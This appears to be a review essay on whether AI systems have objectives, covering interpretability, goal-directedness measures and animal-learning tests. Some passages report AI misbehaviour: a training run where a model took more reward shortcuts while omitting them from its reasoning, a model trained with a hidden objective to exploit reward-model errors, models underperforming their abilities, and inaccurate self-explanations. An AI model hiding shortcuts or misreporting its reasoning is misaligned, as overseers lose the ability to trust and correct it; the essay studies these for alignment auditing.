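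There are two simpler explanations. The first is that the feature for "accountant" might promote "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening the planning features while keeping all the other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so the planned word must work largely through other features, some of which specifically promote "a" or "an". The second explanation is that the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. This is less plausible for another of their tasks, in which the number of dogs falls from five to one and the model has to write "is" rather than "are" before the number. The smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

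The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines, and the largest model completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme. Near the end of the second line, it retrieved the sound it had to match from the end of the first. When the researchers edited the activity at the end of the first line to represent a different sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

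To test for backward planning, researchers removed the last word from the lines that the models had written with and without the edit, then had the models complete them while still pushing them towards the new rhyme. If a model had chosen its earlier words to prepare for the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when completing the edited lines. It did so about equally often for both, so the earlier words had not prepared for the rhyme. The largest model did sometimes plan a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night" could lead it to write "in the night".

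Hanna and Ameisen suggest that longer planning is rare because it is hard to learn, as a model has to work out both which word to aim for and how to prepare for it in each context. They also mention Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan's argument that a model trained to predict the next word of a text never has to continue from its own mistakes. If it wrongly predicts "a" where the text has "an", training penalises that mistake but then gives the model the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from what it has written, so it may put more pressure on the model to plan. This is plausible, but Hanna and Ameisen didn't test it. They studied a single family of fairly small models, so their results don't show how far ahead the largest models plan.

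### Arithmetic from partial rules

Even when a task has a well-known exact method, a model may get the right answer in another way. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models do basic arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules, rather than a general algorithm. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, explain that these rules concern properties such as the range of the numbers, the range of the answer and remainders after division. To add 36 and 59, for example, one rule might favour answers in the nineties and another answers ending in 5, which together give 95.

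Lindsey and colleagues found something very similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One set of features estimated that the sum of 36 and 59 was near 92. At the same time, another set used a memorised table of one-digit sums to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Claude combined the two results to get 95.

Partial rules like these can combine into a completely reliable method. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate is never wrong by more than 4, the nearest number with the correct last digit is always the right answer. The rules can also be widely useful. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active when Claude predicted the year of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. When the researchers replaced it with a "9 plus 9" feature, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

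Sasaki and colleagues studied a task where the partial rules do cause errors. They asked seven models which of two quantities was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. The obvious method is to convert both to the same unit, but a model could instead combine two cues: which quantity has the larger number and which has the larger unit. In this example the cues disagree. The models were usually right when the quantities were very different, but much less accurate when they were close.

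The researchers tried to predict how strongly one model would prefer each answer. In comparisons of metric lengths that differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, the two cues explained 76% of the variation in its preferences, and the true difference explained only 2%. The true difference was always small in these examples, so it could not have explained much. But if the model had converted the units correctly, its preferences should not have followed the cues, so the 76% is good evidence that it relied on them.

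Sasaki and colleagues also edited the models' internal activity. Edits to the difference in numbers and the difference in units changed the answers as predicted more often than edits to the converted quantities. These edits can't show that the models use rough cues, because a model could combine the same two differences exactly. In the example, the first number is about 92 times as large as the second, but its unit is 100 times smaller, so the first quantity must be smaller. A model that made this comparison exactly would always be right without converting anything. The case for rough cues therefore depends mainly on the models' errors. Edits to the converted quantities also worked more often than chance, and Sasaki and colleagues caution that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model.

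### Search in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. When Sasaki and colleagues gave the same kind of comparison to a reasoning version of Qwen-3, it often converted the units in writing and sometimes checked the conversion in both directions. On easy comparisons, it sometimes wrote only that one quantity was clearly larger.

A model that writes out its reasoning can search even if no single pass does. For example, a model asked for the shortest route that visits three shops can write down all six orders, add up the distance for each and choose the shortest. This is explicit optimisation, and the options and scores are stored between passes in text that anyone can read. As with the networks that fit a regression line, the objective may apply only to the current prompt.

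However, the reasoning the model writes may not determine its answer. It might choose a route early and then write calculations that support that choice. Researchers can test this by editing the text, just as they edit internal activity. If they change the total for the best route from 12 km to 21 km and the model then picks another route, the written totals affect its choice. If it still picks the same route, it may have chosen that route before writing the totals, or it may have corrected the altered total.

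A model's description of its own method can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but they had found a different one inside the model. They point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training data, and learns to do arithmetic separately. Claude's explanation couldn't have influenced its answer because it came afterwards. Reasoning that comes before an answer can influence it, but may still leave out something important.

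Training can make such omissions more common. To estimate this effect, Google analysed a small training run, not used for any released model, in which the scoring process had access to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The results cover shortcuts, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

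During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, but words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the change.

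Even at the end of the first run, almost two thirds of the model's shortcuts appeared in its written reasoning, so written reasoning is useful evidence when a shortcut does appear in it. The absence of a shortcut from the reasoning is much weaker evidence that a model took none, especially if the scoring process could see the reasoning during training. Editing the text can't reveal a consideration that is missing from it, so researchers have to look for one in the solutions themselves, as Google did, or in the model's internal activity.

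## Can tests of behaviour show that a system has an objective?

A model's written reasoning can leave out things that affect its answers, so researchers also try to infer its objectives from its behaviour. Whether this can work depends partly on what counts as an objective. If having an objective just means behaving in a way that the objective explains well, a good enough behavioural test can settle whether a model has one. But if an objective has to be something inside the model that causes the behaviour, the test gives only indirect evidence.

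### Is a goal a pattern or a cause?

To predict a system's behaviour using Dennett's intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Dennett holds that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system (quoted in List 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*). *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) points out that, to exclude things like thermometers, attributing beliefs and wants to the system must also explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. On this view, the look-up table in the three-by-three grid can want to reach the flag as much as the search program does.

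Many philosophers think that a goal must be an internal state. Jerry Fodor's version of this view requires beliefs and desires to have both content, such as "there will be a party", and causal powers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply it to language agents, which combine a language model with text files of memories and plans. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town, and one agent's file stated that the agent wanted to plan a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. It has a goal whether a goal must be an internal state or only has to explain behaviour, because the party explains what the agent did and a sentence in its memory helped to cause it. If someone replaced that sentence with one about a chess tournament, we would expect different invitations. A trained network has no such file, so the two views can give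 different answers.

List takes a position between them. He treats successful predictions as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists of, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. He says a goal state causes an action if the system would not take the action without that state, but would still take it in similar circumstances with the state. Checking this directly requires an intervention that changes the state.

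In the 1970s, the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis disagreed about what evidence an interpreter may use to work out a person's beliefs and desires. Davidson allowed only behaviour, while Lewis allowed every physical fact about the person. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies their debate to AI and shows why evidence from inside a system also needs careful interpretation. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents a war, it may believe that one has started, have one as a goal, or only be supposing one.

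### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two ways of explaining a system's actions. A "device" follows a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" chooses actions that do well by some utility function. The researchers combine many possible devices into one weighted mixture and many possible agents into another. If the mixtures give the observed actions probabilities *M*_d and *M*_g, and both kinds of explanation were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

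$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

One test compares two explanations, agent and device, for the movements of a triangle in a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it, which allows about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ rules. An agent takes a shortest path to one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves had a probability of about 1 in 82,000 under a mixture of agents and about 1 in 77 million under a mixture of devices. The moves were therefore about 940 times as probable under the agent mixture.

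When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was hundreds of millions of times as likely as the agent explanation. It was also much more likely when the triangle followed the walls. The agent explanation was still more likely when the triangle took 66 steps instead of 36 to reach the blue balloon, because the balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule.

These results depend on which explanations the observer considers. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It looked like an agent if the observer allowed agents to change goals, but more like a device if the observer assumed that agents keep the same goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and describe the result as a subjective probability.

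The calculation uses only the triangle's actions, so it can't distinguish a program that plans a route from one that has stored it. Orseau and colleagues mention AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without any tree search. Describing the network as a device would mean listing a huge number of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. The intentional stance is therefore a much simpler way to describe the network, even if it only reacts to the board. A verdict of "agent" means that a goal describes the behaviour efficiently. Xu and Rivera (2024) also point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that the method was tried only in small grid worlds.

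### A mouse at a fork

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score. Its example is a mouse at a fork, where cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The proposed goal gives a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

Even a mouse that wants cheese may make mistakes, so the researchers consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the mouse's choices than random guessing does:

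$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. π is the system's actual policy, *U* is the proposed utility function and Π_U is the set of the most random policies. *D* is a decision, Pa_D is what the system can observe when it makes the decision, and |*D*| is the number of options.

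Suppose the mouse takes the cheese side 90% of the time. The policy that predicts it best also takes that side 90% of the time, so its average log probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.693. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (a nat is a unit of information, equal to about 1.44 bits). Other mice would score as follows:

| How often the mouse takes the cheese side | Score (nats) |
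|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

The maximum score for two options is 0.69. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time scores as high as one that takes it 90% of the time, because the goal is equally useful for predicting both. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance, if that seems more natural.

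A look-up table with two entries could replace the mouse: "cheese on the left: go left with probability 90%" and "cheese on the right: go right with probability 90%". It would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so it would also score 0.37. The formula doesn't include how the system chooses, and no refinement of the fork experiment would change that. MacDermott and colleagues base their measure on Dennett's view, so they don't consider this a defect.

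Researchers can restrict the measure to goals about outcomes, such as getting cheese, and exclude goals about actions. This avoids the trivial result that every system maximises a reward for doing whatever it does. The measure also accounts for how hard a goal is to achieve. In a four-by-ten grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to four. The optimal policy's score fell because more policies do well with a larger target, which makes success weaker evidence of a goal. The score stayed high when they used an algorithm to find the best-fitting utility function. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so its behaviour also fitted the narrower goal of reaching only those.

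A theorem in the same paper implies that the score can't show whether a system ultimately wants something or pursues it only as a means to something else. If the mouse can affect whether it gets cheese only by moving a lever, its score for the lever's position must be at least as high as its score for the cheese, even if it ultimately wants only the cheese. This can help researchers, because a system that pursues a distant goal will also appear to pursue the steps towards it, which they can observe sooner.

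MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the score describes behaviour only in the situations tested. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different places.

### Missing cheese and vague goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a hungry mouse looks for cheese in a maze that has none. Every route is then equally good, so the mouse's search looks no different from aimless walking.

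MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, so the mouse scores zero here. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this maze, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. The best answer is that the score measures evidence of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues say themselves that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness, and an empty maze provides no evidence either way. This answer works, but it requires giving up the idea that the score measures how goal-directed the mouse is.

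The other main objection concerns granularity, or how precisely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to stop another mouse from getting it. Any of these goals would lead to the same run. An experimenter can separate some of them by changing the situation, for example by offering bread instead. Animal researchers use a related test, in which they make a food less attractive. Each new test rules out some goals and leaves more finely specified ones, so the list never ends. For safety, though, it would be enough to separate the goals that lead to different behaviour in situations where the difference could do harm. But the observer has to think of those situations and be able to test them.

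Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise attempts to find goals inside a system. Xu and Rivera, for example, trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the same goal can take a different form in every network, so a probe that works on one may fail on the next. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is a good reason to doubt universal goal detectors, but only weak evidence against probes fitted to the activity of a single network, such as those used to read routes in the Sokoban network.

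Rajcic and Søgaard also give the example of a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow. It finds the cheese every time, although nothing inside it represents cheese as such. They conclude that a goal need not be fully encoded inside the system. But the example can also support looking inside. If researchers found that the mouse was tracking yellow, they could predict that it would run to a lemon, which they could not learn by watching it run to yellow cheese, however many times it did so.

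The objections become harder to answer when several agents interact. If two mice compete for the same cheese, one may walk away from it as a bluff. Predicting its choices means modelling what it expects the other mouse to do, and the calculations quickly become impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how behaviour develops in realistic simulations instead of trying to measure goals. They accept that the existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

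### Can't or won't?

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't make full use of it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

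where *R*π is the model's actual score, *R*_random is the score from acting at random, and *R*_able is the score it would get if it made full use of its abilities. A GD of 1 means that the model does as well as it can, even if that isn't very well.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder that makes errors of this size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest.

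With five blocks, two chosen at random have a combined height of 15 cm on average, and the tallest two reach 17.5 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 17 cm but actually averages 16.5 cm, its GD is 1.5/2 = 0.75. The gap between 17 and 17.5 cm doesn't lower its GD, because it comes from a lack of ability.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but built a poor tower after measuring each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

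The gap did not depend only on overall skill. In a task that involved planning two towers and then building them, no model performed perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high GD. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than the others on the whole task, so its GD was lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

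These are good reasons to separate willingness from ability, and the method would work equally well on newer models. It is weaker evidence about internal objectives, because a fixed rule such as "measure every block twenty times and stack the tallest two" could score 1 without representing any goal. A low score is also ambiguous, since Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early may therefore be serving another objective very well. They tested only the goal stated in the prompt, not any goals the models might have of their own.

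### A map inside the model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine tests of behaviour with probes. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to move to a goal square in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model was given the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. Its steps were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a particular layout.

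The most revealing behavioural tests involved a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the steps that were not optimal, 75% went towards the key. In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

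Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association. The success rate alone would not have revealed this, because the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs with a useless key and no door. A small change to the environment exposed an influence that nobody intended. But the tests can't show whether the model has a weak objective of collecting keys or just a habit of moving towards them.

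The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. A non-linear probe was right about 70% of the time and usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions, but it was much worse at finding walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's steps were optimal on the map the probe recovered. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the recovered map, which suggests that the model sometimes acted sensibly on an inaccurate representation of the grid.

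This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because one or two of the four possible steps are usually optimal on any map, so a random step would often match. The model's steps were also optimal more often on the real grid (about 87%) than on the recovered map. Arghal and colleagues think the recovered map did worse because they reduced a blurred map to a single position for the agent and a single position for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps fitted more steps, but this also made the test easier to pass.

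They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten steps all at once. It got the first step right 66.5% of the time using activity from after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% using activity from before. At best, it got the first five steps all right 7.3% of the time, using activity from before the reasoning. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but a decoder could beat that just by learning that people and models often take several steps in the same direction.

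Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it makes the system's behaviour robust, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The probes establish the first condition. To test the last, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved. This affected the model's choices only when they did it in all layers at once, either on the text of the grid or just before the model gave its answer. Replacing the activity on the grid's text in every layer is close to showing the model a different grid. So it is still unclear whether the map that the probes read helps to cause the model's steps.

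Even if it does, the map is a belief rather than a goal, because it records where the goal square is but not that the model is trying to get there. Yetman limits the four conditions to belief-like states for a similar reason. To test for an objective, researchers would have to find activity that represents "go to the goal square", change it to "go to the key", and see whether the model replans its route.

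### Preferences between 500 outcomes

The tests described so far check whether a system pursues a goal chosen in advance. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead asked 23 language models what they prefer. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and had the models choose between two at a time. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

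They then gave every outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), chosen so that the formula

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu(x)-\mu(y), \qquad s^2 = \sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)$$

matched the model's choices as closely as possible. Here *d* is the gap between the average utilities, *s* is the typical random variation in that gap, and Φ converts their ratio into a probability. If *d* is zero, the model should choose each outcome half the time, and if *d* is as large as *s*, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

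Larger models had more coherent preferences. One measure of coherence is how often a model's preferences form a cycle, in which it prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. If every choice were a coin toss, a quarter of all triples would form cycles, but for the largest models less than 1% did. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

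Coherent choices alone show only that a system chooses as if it were maximising a utility function, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If a program always picked the outcome with the higher number in a stored list of 500, its choices would contain no cycles. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This is good evidence that the models contain information about how desirable each outcome is, but not that this information is an objective. A model that has learned to predict human writing needs information about which outcomes people tend to like, whether or not it acts to bring them about. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, and suggest that overlapping training data is the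 reason. This similarity would also be expected if the models were repeating evaluations common in those data.

List describes a more general objection from sceptics, that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts, so its answers may not reflect stable internal states. Averaging over both orders of the options corrects only for inconsistency caused by their order, by making a model that always answers "A" look indifferent. The instructions also require an answer of "A" or "B", so a model must choose one even if it has no preference.

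From GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of lives, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also report that the same model may deny valuing one country's people more if asked directly. Both findings rest on answers to questions, so neither shows how the model would allocate medicine. A stronger test would edit the activity that the probes read, so that an outcome appears more desirable, and check whether the model then works harder to achieve it in a practical task.

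### Looking for a planted objective

In all these studies, nobody knows for certain what objectives the models have, so it's hard to tell whether a test has found them. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, avoided this problem by training an objective into a model. They first taught it about supposed errors in reward models (the programs that score a language model's answers during training), such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a set of specific behaviours.

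Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and they found the hidden objective using a mixture of interpretability, unusual prompts and searches through the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

Of the four studies, this one gives the best evidence that an audit can find an unwanted objective, because the right answer was known. It is also evidence that conversation alone may not be enough. But an objective that arises by accident may be harder to find, since the training data might contain no documents that describe it. The auditors also had reason to expect a problem. A team that finds no unwanted objective in an ordinary model can't tell whether the model has none or the audit missed it.

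### How far can present evidence rule out unwanted objectives?

Developers now have to make such judgements about the models they release. Anthropic argued in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or the success of its alignment training.

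METR described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic is therefore about the model's ability, which Everitt and colleagues distinguish from its willingness. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its objectives are. This kind of evidence weakens as models become more capable, and only evidence about the objectives themselves could replace it.

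## Where does the comparison with humans and animals fail for neural networks?

Because rats can't describe their objectives, psychologists developed a test to tell whether a rat presses a lever to get food or only out of habit. This test is an obvious model for testing neural networks, but networks differ from animals in ways that change what the results mean.

### Making the food unpleasant

A rat's lever-pressing is goal-directed if it depends on the rat knowing that pressing produces food and wanting that food. It is a habit if the lever triggers pressing because food followed pressing in the past. Both kinds of rat press the lever, so experimenters tell them apart using outcome devaluation. They make the food unpleasant after training and check whether the rat still presses the lever.

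Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind for free. They then taught one group to dislike the food it had earned, by pairing that food with an injection that made the rats ill. A control group learned to dislike the free food instead. When all the rats could press the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced anything, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the control group.

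Both groups had acquired an equally strong aversion, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The researchers withheld food during the test because a rat that got the unpleasant food after each press could have learned to stop by trial and error, even if its pressing was a habit. To press less without that feedback, a rat had to combine two facts it had learned separately: the lever produces this food, and this food is now unpleasant. Later versions of the test often use two levers that produce different flavours. If a rat presses only one of them less, a general drop in activity can't explain the change.

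Adams and others later found that rats often continued to press for devalued food after much longer training. Researchers usually interpret this as goal-directed behaviour becoming a habit, although the rats' ordinary performance would not have revealed the change. But in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed it less if they had just drunk alcohol. Some of these rats became more sensitive to devaluation as training went on, and others became less sensitive.

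### Failing the test without a habit

A rat may keep pressing a lever because it doesn't yet know that the food has lost its value. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. After a single injection made the rats ill, they did less of the second action but just as much of the first. They cut back on the first action only once they had tasted the sugar again. A researcher who tested only the first action, before the rats tasted the sugar again, might have wrongly called it a habit.

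Devaluation can also fail in people. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) trained 107 students for either one day or three to press keys for two rewards that were worth money. They then told the students that one of the rewards would now lose them money. Longer training did not produce more habits. Of the 52 students trained for three days, 40 clearly changed their behaviour, compared with 31 of the 55 trained for one day. Those who changed least tended to find the devalued reward more pleasant than the others did, and some had misunderstood the instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent habit in this kind of experiment comes from weak devaluation. Researchers should therefore check that the outcome has lost its value for each subject.

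### Habits that look like planning

Devaluation tests are slow and each yields little data, so many researchers use the "two-step task" instead. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed that a subject can pass this task using elaborate habits.

In their simplified version, a subject chooses between two actions, A and B. A leads to place *a* 80% of the time and to place *b* 20% of the time, while B does the reverse. One place gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these reward rates occasionally swap. Suppose the subject chooses A, lands in *b* and gets a reward. A subject acting from simple habit would become more likely to choose A again, because A came before the reward. A planner would work out that *b* is probably the better place and that B usually leads there, so it would switch to B. Researchers treat this switch as a sign of planning.

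But a table with four entries produces the same switch:

| What happened last time | Next action |
|---|---|
| Reward in *a* | A |
| No reward in *a* | B |
| Reward in *b* | B |
| No reward in *b* | A |

Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that learned this table by trial and error. Between swaps, the table gives the better action 80% of the time, which earns a reward on about 61% of trials, compared with 65% for their planner and 59% for a simple habit. A second agent kept a running estimate of which place was better and took a fixed action for each estimate. It earned about as much as the planner without ever working out where an action would lead.

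Akam and colleagues could tell these agents apart by analysing longer stretches of behaviour or by fitting a model of each agent to the data. This works only if the researcher has thought of the habit the agent uses. Changing the task is a more general solution. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021), the effects of the actions occasionally swapped, so that A usually led to *b* and B to *a*. A planner can adapt once it detects the swap. An agent using the four-entry table would choose the worse action 80% of the time and earn a reward on only 39% of trials, which is worse than choosing at random.

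Akam and colleagues were particularly concerned about heavily trained animals, which have plenty of time to discover such patterns. The concern is greater for networks, since many train far longer than any rat. The Sokoban network, for example, trained for a billion steps.

### The wasp that repeated itself

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see a rigid routine in flexible behaviour. The best-known example is a story about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the story, she does this forty times without pulling the cricket straight in. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent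 but is mechanical.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the wasp anecdote back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre reported that one wasp repeated its routine forty times, but when he tested another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp that stopped repeating the routine after four to seven rounds. The modern version probably came from a book that mentioned their result in the same paragraph, but the writer who popularised the story left it out.

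In 1985, Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test that Keijzer found. She moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for their prey and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. In another species, some wasps go inside to turn round.

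So repetition alone doesn't show that an animal has no goal, and one striking failure doesn't show that a network has none. Researchers found that the Sokoban agent's circling, which had also looked pointless, gave the network time to compute.

### The behavioural gambit

Ecologists often try to predict what animals do without studying how they decide. They work out which behaviour would be best for survival and reproduction, then assume that the animal will behave that way. Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013) named this assumption in *Exposing the behavioral gambit*. The gambit is to assume that psychological mechanisms, such as learning, don't prevent animals from behaving optimally, so whatever simple rules an animal follows will lead to the best behaviour.

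Simple mechanisms can often produce optimal or near-optimal behaviour. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) describes a simple model of associative learning that can arrive at optimal behaviour in many natural situations. *Trust your gut* (2018) found that using the body's state as a source of information is almost as effective as optimal Bayesian learning. For example, an animal with large fat reserves has probably been living where food is plentiful, so it can respond to its reserves instead of calculating how much food to expect.

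But sometimes the rule matters. If one option gives food 70% of the time and another gives the same food 30% of the time, an animal gets the most food by always choosing the first. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* (2024) reports that most animals choose the first only about 70% of the time, which gets them food on 58% of trials. This may be a side effect of a learning rule that works well in general.

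*The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, by Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, gives another example. Birds, insects and fish prefer a food source they discovered when hungry to an equally good one they discovered when well fed. This seems irrational in a laboratory, but in simulations the preference evolves when the environment changes slowly between rich and poor periods, because choosing well matters most when food is scarce.

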